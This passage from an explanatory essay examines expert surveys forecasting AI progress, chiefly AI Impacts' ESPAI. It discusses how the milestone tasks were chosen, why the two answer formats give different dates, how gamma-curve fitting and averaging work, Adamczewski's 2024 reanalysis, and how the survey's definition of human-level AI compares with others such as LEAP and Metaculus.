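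A test can also leave out part of a job by supplying information that a worker would have to find. To cover work they had no real examples of, Wan and colleagues generated questions with a language model, then used another model to check that each question contained all the information needed to answer it. This check is reasonable for a benchmark, since nobody can grade an answer to an impossible question. But in an office, finding the right file and working out what the client wants may take longer than writing the answer.

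Wan and colleagues also simulated workers who use a chatbot, to estimate how much time it could save them. They found that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of US occupations. This is far from automating those occupations, since an accountant who finishes a report in half the time is still doing the job. Wan and colleagues note that the time savings they measure don't guarantee higher productivity or lost jobs. The results also can't be used to check the 2018 forecast that AI would be able to do 60% of human tasks by 2028, because saving time on a task is different from doing it.

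Their comparison with actual use shows why surveys separate feasibility from adoption. For 79% of the tasks on which they predicted substantial savings, Anthropic's data showed little use of its chatbot, Claude. Apart from chatbots' inherent limits, such as being unable to handle physical objects, the main obstacles were privacy and companies' proprietary software. A machine may be able to do a hospital's work even if the hospital won't let a chatbot read its patient records. The true gap may be smaller than 79% suggests, since the savings were simulated and people may do the same tasks with other companies' products.

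Adoption can also come before a whole job is automatable. A haulage company might run driverless trucks on the motorway between two depots and employ people to drive the streets at either end. Many driving jobs could disappear this way years before "truck driver" became fully automatable by ESPAI's definition.

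## What the choice of milestones assumes about progress

In March 2016, five weeks before the first ESPAI wave opened, Katja Grace asked readers of the AI Impacts blog to suggest tasks for the survey (Grace 2016, *Concrete AI tasks bleg*). She wanted tasks that AI could not do yet but might achieve before it surpassed humans at everything. Beating a top Go player in a five-game match, which AlphaGo had done that month, was a task she said would have been a good example "until recently".

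A list made this way contains only what machines couldn't do at the time, so it is partly a record of what its authors thought was hard. Anyone who then uses it to track progress also needs some idea of whether machines will master the tasks in a predictable order and whether success at one means that another is close.

### From 13 drafts to 39 tasks

Grace wanted the list to cover many subfields of AI and to range from tasks that AI could nearly do to tasks that were really hard. She wanted the tasks to be close to narrow projects that a laboratory might run, so that they would be easier to think about. A five-kilometre race for two-legged robots was suitable, but an interpretive dance contest would need too broad a mixture of skills. She also wanted tasks related to specific technical problems, such as learning from one example, and to large changes in the world, such as replacing all drivers.

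Her post included 13 draft tasks, and 12 have a recognisable counterpart in the survey. AI Impacts made several of them harder. Speech has to be transcribed in a noisy room instead of a quiet one, and the machine is allowed one example of a new object instead of ten. Theorems have to be good enough for top mathematics journals, not just any journal, and the Putnam competition for university students replaced the International Mathematical Olympiad for school pupils. StarCraft became easier in one respect, because the final version dropped the draft's limit of a human-like number of moves per second.

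AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) lists 32 "relatively well specified" tasks. Eleven involve language or speech, and eight involve games. The others involve images and video (three), robotics (three), music (two), mathematics (two), programming (two) and physics (one).

At least seven of the 32 tasks are hard because the AI must learn from little or unfamiliar material, such as playing Go after only as many games as a human might play, or translating a language using a single bilingual document. This was a well-known weakness of AI in 2016. The description of the object-recognition task mentions that neural networks often needed hundreds of examples to learn a new category, and several descriptions cite research from 2015 and 2016 on such problems.

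The seven tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023 have no such limits. They are:

- fine-tuning a language model
- replicating a machine-learning study
- running a new study and writing the paper
- building a website that takes payments
- finding and fixing a security flaw in widely used software
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house
- solving a famous open problem in mathematics

Four of the seven milestones begin with a one-sentence description, and all seven require the machine to finish without further human input. By then, the focus seems to have shifted from how much material a machine needs for learning toward whether it can carry out a long job alone. Three of the seven are also pieces of AI research, which suggests an interest in whether AI could speed up its own development.

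The respondents agreed that most of the additions were hard. In 2023, six of the 39 tasks had 50% dates more than ten years away, and four of those six were new (replicating a study, running a new one, wiring a house and solving the open problem). The exceptions were the payment website and the fine-tuning, which had 50% dates of 2028 or sooner.

The additions also partly filled a gap in the original list. In 2016 respondents expected AI to achieve 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, and only three were more than 18 years away: a bestselling novel or story at 33 years, the Putnam competition at 33.8 and publishable theorems at 43.4. If those forecasts had been right, AI would have achieved 20 tasks in the first decade, nine more over the next eight years, and then none for about 15 years, although respondents expected HLMI to take 45 years. Two of the newer tasks, forecast in 2023 to take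 12 and 19 years, give a little more information about the middle of the period.

### Do milestones come in a known order?

Human development suggests an order for machines. A child learns to hold a conversation, passes school exams, and in rare cases goes on to do outstanding science. In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Washington, when AI would reach four milestones:

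- passing the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a human
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine)
- doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize
- going beyond human level to superhuman intelligence

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a sample of 21 people. Eleven worked or studied at universities, six of them as PhD students. Eight worked at AI research organisations, information technology organisations or large companies, and the other two were a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research.

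Each person gave a best guess for every milestone, along with dates for lower and higher levels of confidence. For the Turing test, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives median dates of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. A blog post with the same title as the magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), reports that 15 of the 21 expected a machine to pass by the 2040s, and that a significant share answered "never", particularly for superhuman intelligence.

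Nearly all the experts expected superhuman intelligence to come last or at the same time as another milestone. This follows partly from logic, since a machine that surpasses humans in general could presumably do Nobel-level science too. The experts did not agree on the order of the other three milestones. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version, reports that they strongly disagreed about both timing and order.

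One expert thought Nobel-level science would be easier than the Turing test because a machine taking the test has to hide the ways it is superior to people. Another pointed out that the machine also has to fake human irrationality and emotion, which are no help in science. A third expert thought the school milestone might come first, because advances in language processing could allow a machine to pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. Goertzel and colleagues concluded that the milestones might be reached in any of several orders, depending on how AI develops.

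The survey had 21 respondents, too few to establish which order is more likely. A second blog post, *What Do the Experts Say?* (2010), calls it odd that 42% expected AI to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years while only 38% expected third-grade ability in that period, but the difference is about one person. AI Impacts also points out that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably more optimistic about it than most researchers.

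Some of the disagreement may also come from the wording. "Turing test" has several meanings, and when participants asked which was meant, the organisers encouraged them to think of an hour-long conversation, because a simple chatbot might win a five-minute one by tricks. Someone with the short version in mind would reasonably put the milestone earlier. Still, the experts' reasons were about what each milestone requires of a machine, and a clearer definition would not have settled all of their differences.

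ESPAI has far more respondents, but its order of tasks is also unstable. In 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry four years before a machine could write a good school essay. In 2023 the essay was second in the order and laundry was 24th. For 31 of the 32 original tasks, the 2016 and 2023 orders have a rank correlation of about 0.64, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Noise explains some of the reshuffling, because the 2016 groups were small and 21 of the 31 tasks had dates between six and twelve years away, so a change of a year or two could move a task several places. But noise can't explain a reversal as large as the one between laundry and essays.

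Mixing different kinds of question on one chart can also create an apparent order. The 2016 timeline shows "math research" decades before "AI researcher", but AI Impacts warns against concluding that AI research is harder than mathematics, because the first entry is a task and the second is an occupation. A job called "math researcher" should come later than the task of proving theorems.

### Hard for people, hard for machines

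The respondents' forecasts do not have machines passing the novice first and the champion last. Readers may assume that order because most of the task descriptions measure machines against people.

| Task | Human standard | 2016: years to a 50% chance | 2023: place among 39 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds | Best players | 3 | 3rd |
| Play poker | Good enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | 5th |
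| Transcribe speech in a noisy place | Typical person | 7.8 | 7th |
| Assemble any LEGO set | None stated | 8.4 | 29th |
| Play an unfamiliar computer game | Novice | 12.4 | 25th |
| Write a novel or short story | Good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 33 | 26th |
| Compete in the Putnam | Best entrants | 33.8 | 30th |
| Prove new theorems | Publishable in top journals | 43.4 | 38th |

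In 2016, researchers expected a machine to beat the best Angry Birds players nine years before one could match a novice at a computer game it had barely played. From an engineer's point of view, the gap makes sense because Angry Birds is one game with a clear score, and a program can practise it as often as its developers like. The other task could involve any game, and the machine has less than ten minutes to learn it.

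By 2023, assembling LEGO, which many children can do, was one place ahead in the forecast order of matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, which hardly any adults can do. Roboticists have long been familiar with this mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old were very hard to reproduce. People find seeing and grasping easy because evolution has equipped them for it, but they can't easily explain to a programmer how they do it.

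Human difficulty is still relevant. The three tasks that researchers in 2016 expected AI to master last were all things that very few people can do. Human difficulty seems to be a poor guide mainly when people and machines differ in what they can practise on, or in the knowledge and abilities they start with.

#### Novels and theorems

Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. They connect this with Stanford University's annual review of AI, the *AI Index*, whose 2024 edition reported that AI had overtaken people on several tests of language and images but trailed them in competition mathematics.

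In 2016, the combined dates for the theorems and the novel were only about ten years apart, and the order was less clear than those dates suggest. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within ten years was 5% for the theorems and 1% for the novel. Within 20 years, it was 20% for the theorems and 25% for the novel.

Much of the later widening came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Among respondents who answered in years, the average expected wait for a bestseller, excluding the most extreme answers, fell by six years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys (confidence interval 2.4 to 9.7 years). The same average for publishable theorems did not change, but its interval runs from about seven years shorter to seven years longer, so a moderate shift can't be ruled out. The simplest explanation is that respondents had just seen chatbots write fluent prose and make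 mistakes in arithmetic, and expected both to continue.

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so an AI system can make many attempts at a theorem and learn from the ones that succeed. This advantage is easy to overlook when judging mathematics by how hard it is for people. Novels have no equivalent check, since no program can reliably predict whether one will sell. Grace and colleagues note that AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad three months after the *AI Index* appeared. By 2026 AI developers were claiming new results in research mathematics, and if enough of those claims hold up, AI may well prove the theorems before it writes a bestseller.

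### What one success implies about the next

A task on the list often stands for something broader. Grace wanted tasks related to hard technical problems, so that a machine's success would be a sign of progress on those problems. This works only if the machine succeeds by solving the underlying problem, and it could succeed another way. One expert, for example, thought language processing alone might get a machine through a third-grade exam.

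François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at particular tasks is not evidence of general ability. A system's skill at a task depends on the knowledge its developers built in, how much it has practised, and how well it learns. If developers can add unlimited knowledge or practice, they can reach almost any level of skill without improving how the system learns, and the finished system may be useless at a slightly different task. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it started with. He published a set of visual puzzles for this purpose, each with its own rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples.

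AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, could not have played poker. Its victory came partly from an enormous amount of practice at Go. Someone who took the victory as evidence that AI would soon do other difficult tasks would have been assuming that DeepMind had found a better general method of learning.

Some of the ESPAI tasks partly address Chollet's objection by limiting practice. But the machine that learns an unfamiliar game in ten minutes may first train on any number of other games, and the one that sees a single picture of a platypus may first train on labelled pictures of other animals. A developer could still succeed by supplying enough closely related training material.

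The main reply to Chollet is that developers no longer have to build a separate system for each task. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that one model, GPT-3, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. Current language models can write a school essay, translate a letter and produce a sorting program, which would have been three separate projects in 2016. When one system can do all of these tasks, success at one is some evidence that it can do the others.

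Chollet's argument still has some force here, because training on much of the internet gives a model practice at a vast range of tasks, which may account for many of its skills. For forecasting, however, whether these skills count as intelligence may matter less than whether plenty of suitable training material exists for the next task. There is a great deal of text about translation and programming, but very little recorded experience of folding fitted sheets or pulling cable through a wall. Success at writing essays should therefore lead us to expect AI to do other written work sooner, but should change our expectations about wiring a house much less.

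#### A general system or one built for the job

ESPAI's feasibility rule doesn't specify what kind of system must do the task. A machine that a laboratory spent a year building only to fold laundry would satisfy it, and so would a general household robot that could fold laundry among other things. In 2016 it was natural to imagine the narrow project, so Grace chose tasks close to narrow projects.

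Respondents who imagine a separate project for each task may give dates that are too late if a general model makes a whole group of tasks feasible at once, including ones that no laboratory was working on. They may also be right about a task for a reason that has no bearing on HLMI, because even with hundreds of separate systems, each good at one task, people would still have to build a new one for the next task.

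A few task descriptions require breadth within their own area. The LEGO machine must assemble any set, and the phone-banking system must handle both routine and unusual requests. Even so, a system that can do nothing else could meet these descriptions. If AI Impacts asked respondents whether they expected a general or a purpose-built system to do each task first, it would be easier to judge what success at the task implied.

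### Fixing the list in advance

People often think less of a feat once a machine has done it. In her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck described critics who responded to each success, such as a program playing good draughts, by saying that it wasn't really thinking. If each achievement stops counting as soon as it happens, AI can never appear to make progress.

Writing down the tasks and their predicted dates beforehand makes it harder to claim later that a task was always known to be trivial for machines. In 2016, for example, researchers thought machines were nearly ten years away from writing a good school essay. AI Impacts also kept every 2016 task in its later surveys, whether or not Grace and colleagues thought a machine had already done it.

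A fixed list of milestones can't settle what an achievement means, and people sometimes have good reason to change their minds about its meaning. Before 1997, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, someone might have expected that a machine able to do so would also be good at planning in general. Deep Blue turned out to rely heavily on searching through enormous numbers of positions. It was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test of planning, and Chollet's argument supports that kind of revision. It would not have been reasonable to deny that a machine had won, which a written list helps prevent.

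Even when a list is fixed, people can interpret its milestones more strictly over time. A teacher who has seen many machine-written essays may expect more from an essay before giving it a high grade, although the task description has not changed.

A fixed list of tasks leaves out whatever its authors didn't think of. Neither the 2016 tasks nor the 2023 additions include drawing a picture from a written description, which became one of the best-known uses of AI in 2022. No task involves persuading people or predicting the shapes of proteins, and none involved computer security until 2023. The Turing test is also missing. Language models became famous for holding conversations, but the closest task on the list is telephone banking.

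These omissions can bias an assessment in either direction. Someone who counts only the listed tasks will miss progress elsewhere and may think AI is advancing more slowly than it is. But the list may also leave out abilities that turn out to be essential for HLMI and very hard to achieve, such as keeping a project on course for months. In that case, a long run of successes on the listed tasks would make HLMI seem closer than it was.

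Adding tasks, as AI Impacts did in 2023, reduces the problem but makes totals harder to compare. The share of achieved tasks may fall between two surveys simply because hard tasks were added to the list. Comparing only the 32 original tasks avoids this, but measures progress by what seemed difficult in 2016.

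## How the answer format and the averaging affect the dates

The aggregate forecast in the 2023 survey was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. If AI Impacts had asked every respondent for years, the date would have been about 2040, and if it had asked everyone for probabilities, about 2057. Both question formats used the same definition of HLMI. The date also depends on how AI Impacts combines the answers, though some technical choices matter much less than others.

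### From three answers to one date

In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents state how many years it will be until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they state the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The HLMI question uses 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in the 2016 survey, which AI Impacts kept so that results would stay comparable across surveys.

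The next step is to remove answers that make no sense. A milestone can't have a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and a 40% chance within twenty, because anything that arrives within ten years has also arrived within twenty. Grace and colleagues dropped 555 answers from the 2023 data because their probabilities fell over time in this way. They dropped another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people had probably divided 100% among the dates instead of giving the total chance up to each one. Grace and colleagues also removed incomplete and non-numerical answers, and in total excluded about 8% of the 17,793 answers.

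Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity". In 2022 Grace and colleagues changed these answers to the longest wait any other respondent had given, and in 2023 to 100 million years. They report that the exact 2023 figure made no difference. This makes sense because a milestone a million years away and one 100 million years away both have almost no chance of arriving in the next few centuries.

The smooth curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's three year-probability pairs is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers. The shape, k, determines whether the probability starts to build up at once or after a delay, and the scale, θ, stretches the curve over a shorter or longer period. The density at t years is

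f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The area under this curve up to t is F(t), the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. The fitting procedure chooses k and θ so that the squared differences between F(t) and the three stated probabilities are as small as possible.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. The fit is often close. The median answers for HLMI in 2023 were 5, 20 and 50 years, and a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 gives chances of about 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates. In other cases the fit is poor. For one respondent who put a 90% chance on a milestone arriving within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

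The last step is to average the curves. With n respondents, the mean curve is

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the published 50% date is the year in which F̄(t) reaches 0.5. The curves are necessary because one group gave years and the other gave probabilities, so there is no direct way to average their answers together.

### The same question in two formats

For HLMI in 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away among the 875 people who gave years and 34 years away among the 837 who gave probabilities. The survey assigned people to the two groups at random, so a difference in opinion between them is very unlikely to explain the gap. Curve fitting doesn't explain it either, because the gap also appears in the raw answers. The median respondent who gave years put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at 30% within 20 years and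 50% within 40.

The gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. That shift was still real, since both surveys used both formats. Even the fixed-years group's 2023 estimate of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

The 2016 results on AI Impacts' website show how far the pattern holds for other milestones. In the table, the median date from respondents who gave years is also a date for which the other group gave probabilities, so the two groups' answers can be compared directly.

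| Milestone, 2016 | Median answer in years | Median chance by that date in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% in 40 years | 30% |
| AI researcher | 50% in 50 years | 10% |
| Surgeon | 90% in 50 years | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | 90% in 20 years | 60% |
| Truck driver | 50% in 10 years | 50% |
| Truck driver | 90% in 20 years | 75% |
| Fold laundry | 90% in 10 years | 55% |
| Explain a machine's moves in a computer game | 50% in 10 years | 30% |
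| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 50% in 10 years | 50% |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 50% in 10 years | 57.5% |
| Transcribe speech in a noisy place | 50% in 10 years | 65% |

The fixed-years format produced later dates for all four occupations, although the two groups agreed on when the chance would reach 50% for truck drivers.

For single tasks, the pattern is weaker at the 50% point. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median time to a 50% chance was exactly ten years. The fixed-years group's median chance within ten years was below 50% for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. The difference is much clearer at the 90% point. Sixteen tasks allow a direct comparison, and the fixed-years group gave a lower chance for 14 of them, by at least 20 percentage points in 12 cases. Only about 20 people answered each task question in each format, so the results for individual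 tasks are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain such a lopsided count.

People who gave years therefore seem to have been much more confident that a task would be feasible soon after it reached a 50% chance. For laundry, their median year for a 90% chance was four and a half years after their median year for a 50% chance.

AI Impacts had earlier tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online jobs for pay. The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts from them for most questions. AI Impacts gives no figures for this test, but the result suggests that the effect has more to do with how people answer such questions than with what they know about AI.

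### Possible causes

Grace and colleagues do not say why the formats give different dates, and report no experiment that varied one feature of the format at a time. The explanations below are therefore conjecture, although the existing survey answers are evidence against some of them.

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number a person has just seen. Someone who had five years in mind for laundry might give a later forecast after reading "10 years, 20 years, 50 years". But anchoring should also pull very distant milestones closer, and the 2016 answers about AI researchers showed the opposite. People who answered in years put an even chance 50 years away, while those shown fixed dates ending at 50 years gave only a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by then. AI Impacts could test for anchoring by offering some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years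 and others 20, 50 and 100.

Respondents may also be reluctant to state extreme probabilities. If someone is almost sure that a task will be feasible in 20 years but avoids typing 99%, their forecast will look later than it should. This might explain part of the gap at the 90% point. It doesn't explain the late HLMI dates well, because people who avoid typing 1% would make a milestone look closer. Many respondents also did give extreme answers. Adamczewski found that more than a quarter of the 2023 fixed-years group gave a 100% chance that retail sales would be fully automatable by 2073, and that the group's median chance of FAOL within ten years was 0%.

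A third possibility is that some people in the fixed-years group misunderstood the question. Suppose someone expects a 20% chance of arrival in the first decade, 30% in the second and 50% in the following three decades. The correct answers are 20%, 50% and 100%, but someone who treats the periods separately may type 20%, 30% and 50%, which makes the forecast too late. The exclusions catch this mistake only if the same person gives falling probabilities elsewhere. The mistake can't have been common for the tasks, because the median probabilities usually add up to far more than 100%. For laundry they were 55%, 95% and 99%.

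The fixed-probabilities format may also discourage people from expressing doubt. Asking how many years it will take to reach an even chance implies that the chance will eventually get that high. Someone who doubts it has to type "never" in a box meant for a number, whereas the fixed-years format lets them give a low probability for every date. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, which would be impossible if even one of the 875 answers had been a "never" recorded as 100 million years. So it appears that nobody in that group answered "never" for an even chance. A few people seem to have done so for a 90% chance, since the mean was about 457,000 years, which four such answers would produce. This doesn't show that the format discouraged doubters, but if it did, the fixed-years format should give later dates for both near and distant milestones.

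AI Impacts does not know which format gives better forecasts, so it uses both and gives them roughly equal weight. It says in its *FAQ* that it kept the different versions of its questions after finding in earlier waves that answers depended on the version. This compromise makes comparisons with other surveys harder. When AI Impacts compared its 2016 HLMI forecast with those of older surveys, it used only the answers given in years, because the older surveys had asked for years.

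### What averaging does to a disagreement

Suppose only two people answer, and each has an exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with a shape of 1. The first person's median is 10 years and the second's is 90. The mean curve is then

F̄(t) = 1 − ½ · (2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/90))

| Years from now | First person | Second person | Mean curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 29% |
| 25 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
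| 50 | 97% | 32% | 64% |
| 90 | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |

The mean curve crosses 50% at about 25 years, although the average of the two medians is 50 years. The first person is fairly sure the milestone will have arrived by year 25, which offsets the second person's doubts. After year 50 the first person has almost no probability left to add, so any further rise in the curve depends mostly on the second. In a large survey, the early part of the mean curve likewise depends mostly on people who expect the milestone soon, and the late part on those who expect it much later or not at all.

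Averaging the years directly would be worse, because a few enormous answers would dominate the mean. Among people who answered in years in the 2023 survey, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

### What the 2024 reanalysis changed

Adamczewski's report reanalyzes the 2023 data, and AI Impacts published it with open-source code. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who co-wrote the 2023 survey paper, announced the report in December 2024 in the AI Impacts blog post *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The post recommends the report and does not contain a second reanalysis.

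Adamczewski first replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points. The combined curve hardly moved, even though he informally estimates that the original method fitted more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, but most of the gamma fits were acceptable, and each bad one has little effect on the average. For example, changing one person's chance from 90% to 99.98% adds only about ten points to one of several hundred curves. Standard alternatives to the gamma distribution also made little difference. The flexible curves come from a commercial product that Adamczewski developed, and he published the fitted curves but keeps the full method secret.

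Adamczewski then replaced the mean with the median, which is the middle respondent's probability for each year. This had a large effect on the early and late parts of the curve. For HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, because a few people who are confident of early arrival raise the mean at first and a few doubters lower it later. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly for convenience, because taking the median of the probabilities gives the same result as taking the median of the years.

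Finally, he combined the answers about all tasks and all occupations, with equal weight for each question.

| Analysis of the 2023 data | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published 50% date for FAOL is 2116, and Adamczewski's table has 2110 for the same method.)

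Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from combining the questions. When Adamczewski kept the questions separate, his method gave 50% dates very similar to the published ones. Using the median has more effect on the 80% dates. The year 2843 reflects a minority of respondents whose curves for FAOL are still low after several centuries, and they have much less influence on a median than on a mean.

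Adamczewski combined the questions because he expects readers to remember only one date. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey, of which seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of the seven gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the later FAOL date. The sample is small, but it supports his worry that people quote the survey selectively. However, the combined date of 2073 depends on weighting the questions equally, and it may not be a good forecast of either event if respondents understood them differently. Adamczewski notes that Grace and colleagues already combine two answer formats that disagree.

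Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, and it falls only to 5.05% if the second person says 0.1% instead. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. He couldn't apply this method to the survey without altering the data, because many answers are exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can bring the result down to zero. When he treated every chance below 10% as 10% and every chance above 90% as 90%, the method gave roughly the same results as the ordinary mean. Discounting extreme answers in this way loses information if the most confident respondents have good reasons, but it is a useful safeguard if they are overconfident.

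### The range of answers

In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave chances between 1% and 60% that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. He recommends showing this range around the curve instead of the much narrower band in earlier charts, which showed the uncertainty in the average.

Some of the spread arises because Adamczewski combined answers to different questions in different formats. But the answers vary widely even within one question and one format. In 2023, among people who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years, or 2030 to 2073. That range is two and a half times as wide as the gap between the formats. For FAOL, the same range was 20 to 200 years.

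This is why the spread matters more than the exact headline year. Whether the HLMI date is 2040, 2047 or 2057, a large share of respondents expect it decades earlier or later. The average can be especially misleading for FAOL. Adamczewski found that respondents' fitted chances for 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty, so the average falls in the middle, where there are relatively few respondents.

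## How dates for everything at once compare with dates for single tasks

Since 2012, researchers and forecasting websites have used at least seven definitions of general human-level performance in AI. The 50% dates for them run from 2028 to 2164, a range of 136 years, compared with the 17 years between ESPAI's two answer formats. ESPAI's "every task" and "every occupation" are the strictest of the seven. The others count AI as human-level once it can do most professions, about 90% of tasks, or a short list of tests.

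### The other definitions

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when a single machine would be able to do most human professions no worse than an ordinary person. They called this HLMI too, so the abbreviation refers to different events in different surveys. In 2012 and 2013 they sent 549 invitations to people from a conference on the philosophy of AI and two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They received 170 responses, and the median date for an even chance of such a machine was 2040.

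This date depends heavily on the AGI conferences, which supplied 72 of the 170 responses and had a median of 2040. The medians in the other groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. The results also leave out people who answered "never", seven for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. This barely affects the 50% date but makes the published 90% date of 2075 earlier than it should be.

Müller and Bostrom later wondered whether they should have explained "most". It could mean a majority of the professions in a catalogue, or the professions that most people work in. Machines that could replace drivers, shop assistants and office clerks might meet the second definition long before the first.

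*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. It defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 289 people who answered gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. The definition allows nearly a tenth of these tasks to remain beyond any machine, and it allows the machines to cost more than people.

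Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to all 352 respondents from the 2016 ESPAI wave and gave them the original "every task" wording. They could match 49 people to their earlier answers. This group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size could be due to chance in so small a sample.

The newest definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them in April and May 2026 about a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

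- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of prediction) gave 2047. Panel members gave these dates on the assumption that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They had first estimated the chance of this happening, and the median estimate was 80%.

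A conditional date is earlier than an ordinary 50% date. If there is an 80% chance that the event happens at all, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%. The median expert's conditional chances were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall date is around 2057. (This is only approximate, since it combines medians from separate questions.)

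Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, uses bundles of tests. For its question about "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass four:

- a text-based Turing test
- a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, at the 75th percentile
- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play

The harder bundle, for the "first general AI system", consists of a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, the assembly of a detailed model car from instructions, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and programming problems like those used in job interviews. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the weaker bundle and October 2032 for the harder one.

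A bundle of tests gives forecasters something definite to think about, but it covers only a tiny part of human work. A system could pass all eight tests and still be unable to manage a warehouse.

| Question | Respondents | What AI must be able to do | Human standard | Limit on cost | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 responses from four groups | Most professions | Typical human | None | 2040 |
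| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 AI authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid to do the task | None | 2060 |
| ESPAI, HLMI, 2024 | AI authors | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | 2042 |
| ESPAI, FAOL, 2024 | AI authors | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | 2098 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Panel of experts | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human labour | 2050, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists |
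| Metaculus, weaker bundle, 2026 | About 1,800 volunteers | Four tests | Varies by test | None | 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder bundle, 2026 | About 1,900 volunteers | Four tests | Varies by test | None | 2032 |

The definitions also differ in whether one system has to do everything. Metaculus, LEAP, and Müller and Bostrom require a single system, but a collection of specialised machines could satisfy the ESPAI definitions and the one from 2019. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, requiring one broad system delayed the forecast date for 90% of human tasks by 7.5 years.

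### Strict definitions and late dates

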